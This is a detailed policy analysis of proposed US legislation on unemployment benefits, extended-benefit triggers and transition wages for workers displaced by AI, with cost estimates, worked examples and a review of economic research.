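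Applicants' adjusted gross income (income for tax purposes after certain deductions) in the previous tax year could not exceed the maximum pay subject to Social Security tax, which was $184,500 in 2026. The limit wouldn't apply if, in the past six months, another household member had lost a job or died, or the applicant had separated from a spouse. The exception is sensible because last year's tax return can greatly overstate the current income of a family whose main earner has just lost a job.

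The $250 would rise with consumer prices after the first year. People available for less than 20 hours of work a week would get half. The state would subtract any unemployment benefits, so the cashier with a $58 benefit would receive another $192.

Each recipient would have an account worth 26 weeks of the full allowance, or $6,500. When unemployment is high, up to four 13-week installments could be added, for a maximum of 78 weeks. Because the limit is a dollar amount, someone who drew only part of the allowance each week could collect it for longer. The bookkeeper who had used up 26 weeks of regular benefits could apparently receive the allowance of $250 a week for another 26 weeks.

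When unemployment reached about 7.5 percent, the weekly allowance would also rise for people who had earned at least $10,000 in the previous tax year. Each week they would receive 1.4 percent of that year's earnings, or about 73 percent of their average weekly income, up to two thirds of the state's average wage. Under the bill's wording, both wages from an employer and self-employment income count, although the Office of Sen. Michael Bennet describes this supplement as being for people with documented self-employment.

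States would run the program, and the federal government would reimburse them for all payments and extra administrative costs. The money would come from general federal revenue instead of the payroll tax on employers, with no limit on spending. For every million people receiving $250 in an average week, the program would cost $13 billion a year. About 5 million unemployed people receive no benefits now. If half of them drew the full allowance, the annual cost would be roughly $33 billion, nearly as much as the $38 billion that states paid in all benefits in fiscal 2025. The estimate is rough because some of these people would be ineligible and the money would encourage others to start looking for work.

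### A driver and a graduate

Section 113 would determine the benefits available to a driver who earned $700 a week after expenses until driverless taxis took many of the passengers. The driver would qualify for $525 a week in regular benefits as an employee, but would have only the allowance as a contractor.

Recipients could earn up to $62.50 a week without losing any of the allowance. Above that, they would lose 75 cents of the allowance for each dollar earned, and all of it if they earned more than $250. The table assumes that the state deducts regular benefits dollar for dollar.

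| Driver's earnings this week | Total income as an employee | Total income as a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $525 | $250 |
| $150 | $675 | $334 |
| $300 | $700 | $300 |
| $550 | $550 | $550 |

As a contractor, the driver would have less money after earning $300 than after earning $150. App companies also rarely lay drivers off. More often, rides become scarce and drivers earn less for the same hours, so a benefit that stops at $250 of earnings would exclude many drivers who had lost more than half their income. Wyden could fix this by letting the allowance shrink gradually, reaching zero at earnings of about $396.

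Employee status would also bring practical problems. An agency would have to decide whether a driver logged off because there were too few passengers or because the driver wanted time off. If the app company had never reported the driver's pay, the first claim could begin with a long dispute about whether the driver was an employee.

The allowance would do more for a 22-year-old graduate who has never had a job. It would pay $250 a week for 26 weeks, and the graduate wouldn't have to prove that AI was the reason nobody was hiring. Parental income wouldn't count unless the rules changed. The allowance is the only part of the proposals that would give money to someone shut out by the fall in entry-level hiring. But the $6,500 total would mostly give the graduate time to search. If entry-level jobs in the graduate's field have disappeared for good, he or she will still need a different occupation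 when the money runs out.

A graduate with a campus job might also qualify for regular benefits if the state treated the end of that job as a layoff. If the graduate earned $2,000 in their best quarter, the regular benefit would be $115 a week and the allowance would add $135. The weekly total would still be $250, but the account would last about 12 weeks longer because the graduate would draw it down more slowly.

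### Fraud and the incentive to work

The strongest reason for caution about fraud is Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which also paid people without an employer and had a very high rate of improper payments. The allowance could be even harder to check in one respect, because it requires no work history. A fraudulent application in the name of a student or retiree with no recent wages would look much like a genuine one.

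The 2025 bill would require people who lied on an application to repay the money, bar them from further payments and make them subject to federal prosecution. Applicants would need to keep records of their job search and show them to the state on request. People claiming the higher payment would also need tax forms or pay stubs. But the bill leaves the standards for the basic allowance largely to the Secretary of Labor, who would have three months to issue regulations. It doesn't specify how states should verify identities or get access to tax records.

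A flat payment removes one kind of fraud, because applicants can't get more by exaggerating their past income. Most states also have better identity checks than they did in 2020. Wyden and Crapo's *Unemployment Insurance Integrity and Accessibility Act* would extend the deadline for prosecutions, but only for the pandemic programs, so it would not help here.

The allowance could also discourage some people from taking low-paid jobs. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pays $290 a week. Someone who worked 20 hours at that wage would earn $145 and keep about $188 of the allowance, for a total of $333, about $43 more than the full-time job pays.

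Few jobs pay so little now, and recipients would have to keep looking for work and accept suitable offers. Evidence from states that ended pandemic benefits early, in 2021, also suggests the effect would be modest. But those programs were temporary, and people may respond differently to an allowance they know is permanent.

The 2025 rules have some gaps that would make this problem worse. Full-time students could apply if they were available to work at least eight hours a week, so a student looking for a weekend job might collect $125 a week. The rules also don't set a waiting period between using up one account and opening another. And unlike regular benefits, the allowance wouldn't depend on why the last job ended, so a person who quit for no particular reason could receive $250 the following week. Congress could make people who quit without good cause wait a month or two for their first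 payment, which would still leave them some support if they couldn't find another job.

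## Longer benefits when unemployment rises

Extended benefits, the extra weeks of unemployment insurance for people in states with high unemployment, date from a 1970 federal law. No state paid them in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). That is appropriate when unemployment is low, but the program has also started late and stopped early in recessions. Title II of the workers bill would rebuild it.

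### How extended benefits work now

Two unemployment measures can trigger extended benefits. The insured unemployment rate is the share of the insured workforce claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The total unemployment rate is the familiar figure from the government's monthly household survey, averaged over three months. It is usually higher than the insured rate because most unemployed people don't receive benefits.

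Every state must use one trigger and may adopt others, as Bell, Hedin and colleagues explain in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers*.

| Measure | Level needed | Comparison with earlier years | Most weeks added | Required of states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5% | At least 120% of its average at the same time in the past two years | 13 | Yes |
| Insured rate | 6% | None | 13 | No |
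| Total rate | 6.5% | At least 110% of its level in either of the past two years | 13 | No |
| Total rate | 8% | At least 110% of its level in either of the past two years | 20 | No |

Some workers get fewer weeks than the table shows. In most cases a state adds 13 weeks or half the length of its regular benefits, whichever is less, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank. Alabama pays regular benefits for up to 14 weeks, so it would add only seven. Workers there would get at most 21 weeks in a recession, fewer than most other states offer even in a boom.

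The federal government and the state each pay half the cost of the longer benefits, so a state that adopts an optional trigger commits to spending more while a recession is draining its trust fund. Only 10 states had a trigger based on the total unemployment rate before the pandemic, and about half of states had one by March 2021.

### Late on and early off

The comparison with earlier years can end extended benefits while unemployment is still high but no longer rising. California's extended benefits began in February 2009, more than a year into the recession. They ended in May 2012 with unemployment still near 11 percent, because the rate had been about that high for years. This happened even though Congress had lengthened the comparison to three years to prevent it.

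The insured rate has a different flaw, because since 1980 it has left out people already drawing extended benefits. When claimants use up their regular benefits and move to the extended program, the rate falls as if they had found jobs.

Minnesota lost its extended benefits this way in December 2020. The official insured rate had dropped to 4.80 percent, below the 5 percent trigger. When Bell and colleagues included the missing claimants, the rate was 7.41 percent. In the last week of payments, 25,302 Minnesotans were drawing extended benefits. By April 2021 the same thing had happened in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been collecting when the payments stopped.

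Congress has usually extended benefits through temporary programs, which it created in nine recessions or their aftermath from 1958 to 2020, by the Congressional Research Service's count. One of these programs ran from July 2008 to December 2013 and lapsed five times while Congress argued over renewal. Even a short lapse can delay benefits for months. In December 2020, Congress renewed the pandemic programs within days of their expiry, but about 185,000 Californians who had run out of benefits couldn't file for more until March.

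Congress has voted for longer benefits nine times in 62 years, so workers would probably get them in the next recession with or without Wyden's bill. Automatic triggers would mainly change how soon the payments start and whether they lapse. They would also take the decision away from Congress, which can now fit each extension to the recession and to what it is willing to spend. The details of the formula matter a great deal because it can't make those adjustments.

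### The new triggers and the 52 weeks

Title II has the same section headings as the corresponding part of Wyden's 2025 bill. The rules below come from the 2025 Senate text, and Wyden may have changed some of the numbers since.

The proposal would require every state to use the total unemployment rate, regardless of state law, and would drop the comparison with earlier years. A state would qualify based on either its own three-month average or the national one.

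| Three-month average unemployment | Extended benefits | Total with 26 weeks of regular benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5.5%, but the national average is at least 0.5 points above its low of the past year | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 5.5% to under 6.5% | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 6.5% to under 7.5% | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 7.5% to under 8.5% | 39 weeks | 65 weeks |
| 8.5% or more | 52 weeks | 78 weeks |

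Unless Wyden has kept the old headings but redesigned the program, benefits would last up to 78 weeks in total at 8.5 percent unemployment and 52 weeks at 6.5 percent. The summary of the 2025 bill from the Office of Sen. Michael Bennet refers to "52 total weeks of EB", meaning extended benefits, which a claimant can draw only after using up the regular 26 weeks. News reports instead treated 52 weeks as the whole period of payment. CBS News wrote that the workers bill would "double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks", and Blake compared 52 weeks at 8.5 percent unemployment with the current 26.

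The bookkeeper who earned $1,000 a week would receive $750 a week under the proposal, for a total of $39,000 over 52 weeks or $58,500 over 78 weeks.

The 2025 text provides more weeks than its summary describes. If the national average has risen by half a point and unemployment is also at 5.5 percent or more, the text adds 13 weeks to the number in the table. In a severe recession, that would bring extended benefits to 65 weeks and total benefits to 91 weeks, close to the 99 weeks that some states offered after 2008.

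The national trigger would also extend benefits in states with no shortage of jobs. North Dakota's unemployment rate was about 4 percent in 2010, when the national rate was above 9 percent. Under the 2025 rules, workers there could have drawn extended benefits for more than a year while local employers struggled to fill vacancies. Congress could avoid this by using the national rate only for the first 13 weeks and each state's own rate for the rest.

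Several smaller changes address past failures. The insured rate would count people on extended benefits, which would have kept Minnesota above 5 percent. A state whose extended benefits had just ended could restart them at once, instead of waiting 13 weeks. Claimants with weeks of benefits left when the trigger switched off could keep drawing benefits for up to six months. Extended benefits would also be exempt from the automatic budget cuts known as sequestration.

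The bill would drop the separate federal job-search rules for people on extended benefits and let each state apply its own. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed by the Trump administration, would instead require claimants nationwide to complete at least five search activities a week. If that minimum also applied to extended benefits, someone who drew all 78 weeks would have to complete at least 390 activities, many of them when few jobs were open.

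### Who would pay

The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, and states couldn't count the extended benefits drawn by an employer's former workers when setting its tax rate. This would remove the states' main reason for avoiding generous triggers. It would also give states less reason to check recipients' job searches or help them find work.

The 2025 text doesn't provide a new source of money. The federal unemployment tax, which now pays the federal half of extended benefits, raised about $7.2 billion in fiscal 2025, and running the system cost about $5 billion. At that year's average benefit of $464 a week, paying extended benefits to a million people for a year would cost about $24 billion. More than five million people were drawing extended or emergency benefits in early 2010. Paying the same number today would cost about $120 billion a year, before counting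 the higher weekly benefits under title I. The Treasury would have to lend or give the program most of the money, as it did after 2008.

### The triggers in 2008 and in 2026

The table applies the new rules to the recession that began in December 2007 to show how the outcome would have differed from what happened. It uses national unemployment figures as later revised. The government publishes each month's figure early in the next month.

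| Data for | Three-month average | Extended benefits under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | 5.0% | 13 weeks |
| July 2008 | 5.6% | 26 weeks |
| December 2008 | 6.9% | 39 weeks |
| February 2009 | 7.8% | 52 weeks |
| April 2009 | 8.7% | 65 weeks |

Workers in every state would have qualified for 13 more weeks by March 2008, about four months before Congress's emergency program began. In California, where the housing collapse started early, the state's unemployment rate would have triggered extended benefits in late 2007, more than a year before they actually began. By early 2009, Californians could have drawn 65 weeks. The payments also wouldn't have stopped in 2012, because an unemployment rate near 11 percent would have been enough by itself to continue them.

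The half-point trigger would have been slow to switch off. It switches off only when the national average has fallen for two months in a row, is below 5.5 percent, and is less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger came on. After 2008, the country didn't meet all three conditions until spring 2015. Workers would have had at least 26 weeks of extended benefits until then, well over a year after Congress decided to end the emergency program.

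This trigger closely follows a recession indicator that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 to start stimulus payments automatically. The indicator had an excellent record until July 2024, when it signaled a recession that never came. Under the 2025 rules, that signal would have made every state start paying extended benefits. The error would have been affordable, at about $8 billion for a full year of extended benefits. That estimate assumes that a third of the roughly 5.4 million people who start drawing benefits in an ordinary year would use up their regular benefits and then draw ten more weeks.

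With unemployment at 4.0 percent, none of the national triggers would be on in late 2026. If that rate is close to the low point, the three-month average would have to reach about 4.5 percent to set off the half-point trigger, or roughly 860,000 more unemployed people than now. Reaching 5.5 percent would take about 2.6 million more than now. The Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) projected annual rates between 4.2 and 4.6 percent through 2036, but such long projections aren't meant to predict recessions. Individual states could still qualify without a national downturn. California's rate was around 5.5 percent in the second half of 2025, so its residents might have drawn 13 more weeks of benefits.

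### Do longer benefits keep people out of work?

People who can collect benefits for longer stay out of work longer, on average. Katz and Meyer (1990), in *The Impact of the Potential Duration of Unemployment Benefits on the Duration of Unemployment*, used claims records from the late 1970s and early 1980s. They estimated that each additional week of available benefits lengthened the average recipient's unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. At that rate, a 13-week extension would add between two and three weeks.

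Missouri provided a cleaner test in April 2011, when its legislature abruptly cut the maximum length of benefits for new claimants from 73 weeks to 57. *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2018) compared people who filed just before the cut with people who filed just after. Each week of benefits removed shortened the time out of work by about a quarter of a week, or about four weeks for the whole 16-week cut. The state's unemployment rate also fell by about as much as those faster returns to work implied, which suggests that the claimants weren't mostly taking jobs that other people would have got.

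Other economists found much smaller effects in the same period. Rothstein (2011), in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession*, used the household survey and differences in when and where the extensions applied. He estimated that the extensions had raised the national unemployment rate in early 2011 by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who kept looking for work, as the benefit rules require, instead of giving up, which raised the unemployment rate without reducing employment.

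The sharpest disagreement is about how employers respond. If benefits let workers hold out for higher pay, companies may create fewer jobs, and a study that follows individual claimants would not detect this. In *The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment*, Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2015) studied the end of the emergency program in December 2013 by comparing neighboring counties in different states, which lost different numbers of weeks of benefits. They concluded that the cutoff had created about two million jobs in 2014.

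In *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Aggregate Employment* (2021), Boone, Dube and colleagues also compared neighboring counties and found no significant effect on employment. Their most precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than about 0.3 percentage points in the share of people with jobs. One reason the results differ is that Hagedorn and colleagues used local employment figures that the government partly estimates with models, whereas Boone and colleagues used counts from employers' tax records, which are more reliable for a single county.

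States get longer benefits because their unemployment is high, which makes it hard to measure how longer benefits affect unemployment. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) addresses this problem by using errors in the early unemployment figures. Some states crossed a trigger only because the first estimate was too high, and so paid more weeks of benefits than similar states did. These accidental extensions had little effect on unemployment. The results imply that going from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

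The larger extensions after 2008 therefore probably kept some people unemployed, but they explain little of the unemployment rate, which reached 10 percent. This evidence supports the upper tiers of Title II better than the half-point trigger, which could start payments when unemployment is only 4.5 percent and most people who search harder can find a job.

Even so, there is a good reason to lengthen benefits in a recession. *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2012), a study of 20 years of German data, found that an additional month of benefits discouraged work only slightly less in recessions than in booms. But far more people used up their benefits in recessions, so more of the money for extra months went to people who would have run out of benefits anyway.

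### Effects on spending

Families cut back sharply when benefits run out, even though they know the date in advance. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), Ganong and Noel used bank records to follow people through unemployment. Spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6 percent when benefits began and by a further 12 percent in the month benefits ended. Extended benefits postpone the second drop, and some people find work before it comes.

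When unemployed people cut their spending in a recession, other people lose their jobs too. *Unemployment Insurance in Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Kekre 2023) uses a model of the US economy in which longer benefits weaken job search but strengthen demand. In the model, unemployment after 2008 would have been up to 0.4 percentage points higher without the extensions. This estimate depends partly on how the model represents monetary policy. The Federal Reserve had already cut interest rates almost to zero and couldn't easily make up for weak demand. If it had room to cut rates in the next recession, extended benefits would reduce unemployment less.

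Evidence from the housing market is more direct. In *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer*, Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018) compared laid-off homeowners in states with more and less generous benefits. They estimated that the federal expansions after 2008 prevented about 1.3 million foreclosures. Preventing a foreclosure helps the family most, but it also helps the neighbors and the bank.

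### Job losses too narrow to set off a trigger

AI could put hundreds of thousands of people out of work without triggering extended benefits. About 1.5 million people work as bookkeepers or in closely related clerical jobs. If software eliminated half of those jobs within a few months and none of the 750,000 people found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by just over 0.4 percentage points, too little to activate even the most sensitive trigger in the 2025 bill. The actual rise would be smaller, because some of those people would find other jobs or retire.

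Slow job losses are even less likely to trigger longer benefits, because the half-point trigger measures only the rise in unemployment over 12 months. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points every year, that trigger would stay off, and the rate would take almost four years to rise from 4.0 to 5.5 percent. Bookkeepers laid off in the first three years would get only 26 weeks of regular benefits, though their chances of finding another bookkeeping job might be as poor as in a deep recession. At the pace Goldman Sachs estimated in June, AI would raise the unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a point a year.

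Local job losses can also have little effect on a state's unemployment rate. About 20 million people work or look for work in California, so 100,000 unemployed technology workers in the Bay Area would add only half a percentage point to the state's rate. That wouldn't set off the half-point trigger, which applies only to the national rate. A state trigger would catch more local shocks, but state figures come from small samples, and the errors that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues exploited would set it off by mistake more often.

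Congress could instead give more weeks of benefits to people in occupations where an unusually large share of claimants use up their regular ones. State agencies already have much of the information needed, as California's tracker of claims by occupation shows. This approach would reach displaced bookkeepers even while unemployment was still 4 percent, and no one would have to prove that AI was responsible. But agencies would have to decide who counted as a bookkeeper, and claimants would have a reason to describe their old jobs in whatever way got them more weeks.

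A separate unemployment program only for AI job losses would be harder to run. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before Wyden's drafts, lists eligibility rules and the need for Congress to keep renewing it among the difficulties. The institute prefers larger and longer benefits for everyone who loses a job. Longer benefits would help displaced bookkeepers only if the extra weeks were available when unemployment was low, and under Title II they mostly wouldn't be. Transition wages, which could provide up to 26 more weeks for people who retrain, would depend on why a worker lost the job, not on the state's unemployment rate.

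## Transition wages for workers displaced by AI

People who lose a job to AI would receive transition wages while they study for a different one. Eligibility would depend on why the job disappeared, which is much harder to establish than how much someone earned or whether they quit.

### What Wyden has announced

Section 301 of the workers bill would create the transition wage program, and section 302 a scholarship pilot. The Senate Finance Committee describes the wages in one sentence, as help for "workers who have been displaced by AI disruption" to pursue education and retraining for higher-paying jobs. In its announcement, the committee doesn't specify the weekly amount, which courses would qualify or which agency would decide whether AI had displaced someone.

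The one-sentence description leaves unclear who would qualify and which courses would count. Blake describes the recipients as people displaced by technological change, which could include a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine that uses no AI. If "higher-paying jobs" means jobs that pay more than the worker's old one, a programmer who had earned $2,500 a week would find few qualifying courses, while a former cashier could choose among hundreds.

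Wyden wants to tax data center operators to pay for this kind of help, but he had not decided how to spend the money when the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published his white paper in August. According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, he asked for comments by August 31 on possible uses, while giving priority to direct aid for people harmed by AI adoption. If Congress passed the workers bill without the tax, transition wages would need another source of funding.

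### 26 weeks or two years

News reports give two different lengths for the payments. Blake writes that workers could get up to 26 more weeks of support while retraining, then cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. She doesn't explain how the two figures relate, and the committee's announcement gives no length.

Transition wages might last 26 weeks and begin after other benefits end. When unemployment is 8.5 percent or higher, a worker could draw 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 weeks of extended benefits and 26 weeks of transition wages, a total of two years. In ordinary times the total would be one year.

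Another possibility is that people who retrain would get two years of support regardless of the unemployment rate, and some would get another 26 weeks. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the older federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, offers a precedent. Its 2002 rules allowed up to 104 weeks of payments, including regular benefits, and 26 more weeks for people who needed remedial classes.

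The published accounts don't make clear which explanation is right. For someone who receives $600 a week when unemployment is low, 26 weeks of transition wages would be worth $15,600. If the two years included 26 weeks of regular benefits, the remaining 78 weeks of transition wages would be worth $46,800.

### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, reasoning that lower tariffs would benefit the country as a whole but put some people out of work. It is the closest precedent for transition wages because it too limited retraining pay to people whose layoffs had a particular cause.

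Workers, their union, their employer or a state agency could petition the Department of Labor on behalf of everyone in a workplace or part of a company. Investigators sent the company a questionnaire and could ask its customers whether they had switched to imports. Workers could also qualify if the company had moved their work abroad. The department had 40 days to decide, though it often took longer. A certification covered people who had lost their jobs in the year before the petition and anyone the company laid off for the same reason in the two years after the decision.

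Each worker then applied to the state for income support and training. The state approved a course if no suitable job was available without it, the course was likely to lead to one, and the cost was reasonable. The federal government paid the tuition. Weekly payments started when regular unemployment benefits ran out and were normally the same amount. Under rules Congress passed in 2015, a worker could receive income for up to 130 weeks, including the weeks of regular benefits. Workers generally had to enroll in training within 26 weeks of the layoff or the certification, whichever came later.

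From 1975, the payments replaced 70 percent of former wages, up to the average wage in manufacturing. Congress cut them to the level of state unemployment benefits in 1981, after mass layoffs in the car industry had made the program expensive. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Stettner (2021) said that the program had become less generous, especially in how much pay it replaced. He compared it unfavorably with the program that compensated timber workers when Congress expanded Redwood National Park. If Wyden tied transition wages to regular benefits, the 75 percent rule in title I would remove much of this problem for all but well-paid workers.

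Trade Adjustment Assistance also missed many of the people it was meant for. Workers can't petition for a program they have never heard of, and a company closing a plant has little reason to tell them about it. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends that any program for AI job losses match the scale of the disruption and deliver help quickly.

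Congress let the program lapse after June 30, 2022. Workers already approved could keep their benefits, but the department could no longer certify new groups. Since then, nearly 200,000 workers who may qualify have gone without help, according to a Senate release collected on the website Capitol Releases. The department would have rejected some of their petitions, so fewer than 200,000 people lost aid they were entitled to.

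Wyden, Schumer and Warren are among the sponsors of a bill to renew the trade program through 2031, according to another release on Capitol Releases. A larger overhaul, the U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would also extend it to workers at public agencies. If Congress both revived the program and created transition wages, it would need a rule for workers who qualify for both. For example, if a call center moved its work to a contractor in Manila whose staff use AI to handle twice as many calls, its former employees could attribute their job losses to either trade or AI.

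### A customer service agent, week by week

Suppose a customer service agent who earns $800 a week loses the job in January 2028, when the company switches most of its calls to an automated system. Under title I, the agent would receive $600 a week in regular benefits. The agent enrolls in a 48-week practical nursing course.

The table is based on the assumptions that transition wages equal regular benefits, that the certification process resembles the one for workers displaced by trade, and that unemployment is too low to trigger extended benefits.

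| Week | What happens | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent claims regular benefits | $600 |
| 2 | Former colleagues petition for certification | $600 |
| 8 | The agency certifies the group | $600 |
| 9 | The nursing course begins | $600 |
| 26 | Regular benefits run out, after a total of $15,600 | $600 |
| 27 to 52 | Transition wages replace them | $600 |
| 53 to 56 | The agent finishes the course | $600 if support lasts two years; no transition wages if it lasts 26 weeks |
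| 57 | The agent looks for a nursing job | Probably none, because the payments are for retraining |

The agent would need approval for the course well before transition wages began. People on regular benefits normally have to be available for work, which is difficult with a full schedule of classes. Federal law bars states from cutting off someone's benefits for attending training approved by the state agency, but a student who enrolls without approval could lose the $600.

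With a 26-week limit, the agent would be $2,400 short in the last month of the course. The jobseeker allowance could cover part of that. Under the 2025 rules, it would pay $250 a week, or $125 if classes left the agent free to work for less than 20 hours.

A slow decision would do more damage. If certification took until week 24, a cautious agent might wait for it before enrolling and find that the next course started in week 35. Regular benefits would run out in week 26, leaving the agent eight weeks without benefits before classes began. Even if the agent could then draw all 26 weeks of transition wages, they would end in week 60, but the course would run until week 82. Trade Adjustment Assistance allowed temporary waivers of the training requirement when no course was available, and transition wages would need a similar rule.

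The timetable also favors short courses. A two-year college degree that began in week 9 would end in about week 100, so a 26-week limit would leave the agent without transition wages for just over half of the program. The agent might choose a 20-week certificate because the wages would last long enough to finish it, even if the degree offered much better prospects.

### The scholarship pilot

Transition wages would help with rent and food, but workers in training also have to pay tuition. Section 302 would set up a pilot program to help them with tuition, according to Blake's summary of the Roll Call report. Because it is a pilot, it would probably not reach everyone who receives transition wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance, by contrast, paid for training as part of the main program, although its training budget was limited.

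Someone outside the pilot could apply for a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for low-income college students, which is worth up to $7,395 a year. The formula uses income from two years earlier, when the customer service agent was still working. College financial aid offices can adjust the calculation for a job loss, but the agent would have to know to ask for this.

If more people apply than the pilot can accept, the government could award the scholarships by lottery. Researchers could then compare winners with losers to measure whether free tuition leads more people to finish a course and find better-paid work.

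### Showing that AI caused a layoff

Employers rarely lay people off for only one reason. For example, a call center might have 100 agents who each handle 100 calls a day. If weak sales reduce daily calls from 10,000 to 8,000, and in the same year new software lets each agent handle 125, the company needs only 64 agents and lays off 36.

Without the software, the company would have needed 80 agents and laid off 20. AI therefore caused 16 of the 36 layoffs, but no record can show which 16. A rule that required AI to be the main cause could exclude all 36 workers, because the software accounts for fewer than half of the layoffs. A looser rule could cover everyone, including the 20 who would have lost their jobs anyway.

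Congress has tried both a strict and a looser test of causation for aid to workers displaced by trade. A 1962 law required workers to show that tariff cuts were the major cause of rising imports and that those imports were the major cause of their unemployment. The government approved no workers until 1969. The Trade Act of 1974 dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, even if other causes mattered more. Many more workers qualified, and the program spent about $1.6 billion on income support in 1980.

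Job losses from AI would often be harder to trace than those from imports. Customs records show what crossed the border, and customers can report that they now buy from a foreign supplier. But evidence that software replaced a call-center agent is mostly in the employer's files, such as staffing plans and call records. AI may also have changed the job long before anyone lost it. Sen. Warner's office's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) describes AI as mainly changing the nature of jobs for now, rather than directly eliminating them. If software takes over a third of an agent's tasks in March and the company merges two teams in November, the layoff notice might mention only a reorganization.

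Employers could skew the decision by overstating or understating AI's role in layoffs. A company could blame AI to help its former staff at no cost to itself, and doing so might also impress investors. But a company that feared bad publicity or a future tax on automation might deny that AI contributed. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, a problem that also affects the bills requiring companies to report AI-related layoffs.

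Job losses at small employers would also be harder to investigate. Trade investigators could often settle hundreds of claims by examining one factory, but software might eliminate one bookkeeping job in each of a thousand dental offices, which would take a thousand investigations. Trade Adjustment Assistance avoided such cases by requiring more than one job to be at risk. The same rule for AI would exclude many of the people Wyden wants to help.

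The law would also have to define AI. Officials might have to decide whether an automated phone menu counts, or accounting software that added a chatbot last year. A similar problem arose under the trade law, which covered workers who produced "articles". For years, the Department of Labor rejected programmers whose work had moved abroad because it did not count software sent over the internet as an article. It changed its policy in 2006 after a series of lawsuits.

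### Using occupations instead

Congress could avoid investigating employers by publishing a list of occupations in which AI was displacing workers. Anyone laid off from a listed occupation would qualify, so a worker could get an answer in the first week and enroll in a course at once. Speed matters more than precision if people have only 26 weeks of regular benefits in which to choose and start a course.

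If officials based the list on exposure to AI, it would include many people with good prospects, such as the experienced workers whose numbers have grown even in the most exposed occupations. A list based on falling employment and long periods without work would be more useful, but it would lag behind job losses, so the first people displaced from an occupation would get nothing.

Any list would also exclude displaced workers in other occupations. If a hospital replaced a ward clerk with scheduling software, she would not qualify unless ward clerks were on the list. Unions and trade associations would lobby to add their members' jobs, and officials would find it hard to remove an occupation once people relied on the benefit.

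If applicants did not have to prove that AI caused their job loss, anyone who lost a job could get transition wages by entering an approved course. No one displaced by AI would be denied for lack of proof. But the program would also pay people who had already planned to go back to school, and some who could easily have found another job in the same line of work.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the three options for 10,000 people who lose their jobs, 1,000 of them because of AI. In this example, a strict test recognizes half of the AI cases and wrongly accepts 2 percent of the others. Of the 10,000 people, 3,000 worked in listed occupations, including 600 of those displaced by AI.

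| Test | Displaced by AI and accepted | Displaced by AI and refused | Accepted despite another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that AI was the main cause | 500 | 500 | 180 |
| Listed occupation | 600 | 400 | 2,400 |
| No test of cause | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

The last column overstates the cost of having no test, because most of the 9,000 wouldn't spend months in a classroom to collect the money. If 5 percent of the roughly 5.4 million people who start drawing benefits in an ordinary year retrained and received $600 a week for 26 weeks, transition wages would cost about $4.2 billion a year. If the same share retrained after the roughly 142,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI through November 2026, the cost would be about $110 million. Even the larger sum is much less than the $24 billion a year that higher regular benefits might cost.

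### A special program or help for everyone

Fairness is one argument for ignoring why a worker lost a job. Two agents at neighboring call centers may have the same skills, rent and prospects. If software replaced one and the other's employer went bankrupt, paying only the first to retrain would be hard to justify. Stettner counted three million Americans displaced from 2015 to 2017, when unemployment was low and ChatGPT had not been released. The Economic Policy Institute also prefers to help everyone who loses a job.

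A general program would also be ready before anyone knew how many jobs AI would eliminate. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of the losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. A program that serves people in every industry may also be politically safer. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, while regular unemployment insurance, which has far more beneficiaries, continued.

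Supporters of a special program can answer that AI may destroy whole occupations, so the workers it displaces need more than time to find a similar job. Michael Ryan, a finance writer, told Newsweek that "finding another job and rebuilding a career are two very different problems". He is right, but that is a reason to help anyone whose occupation is shrinking, whether or not AI is the cause. Congress could base eligibility on workers' job prospects. Federal job-training law already has a category for workers who are unlikely to return to their previous occupation, and state agencies use statistical models to predict which claimants will run out of benefits. Neither requires the agency to find out why the employer cut the job.

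The argument from compensation is stronger. If AI makes the country richer by making some people's skills worthless, the winners arguably owe those people something they don't owe everyone who loses a job. Congress used similar reasoning when it cut tariffs in 1962. A special program also costs less, which could make it easier to pass. The economist Robert Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, offers another design aimed at disruption from AI. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would set up a national board to support training in response to AI. Such a board can pay for more places on courses without first determining why each student lost a job.

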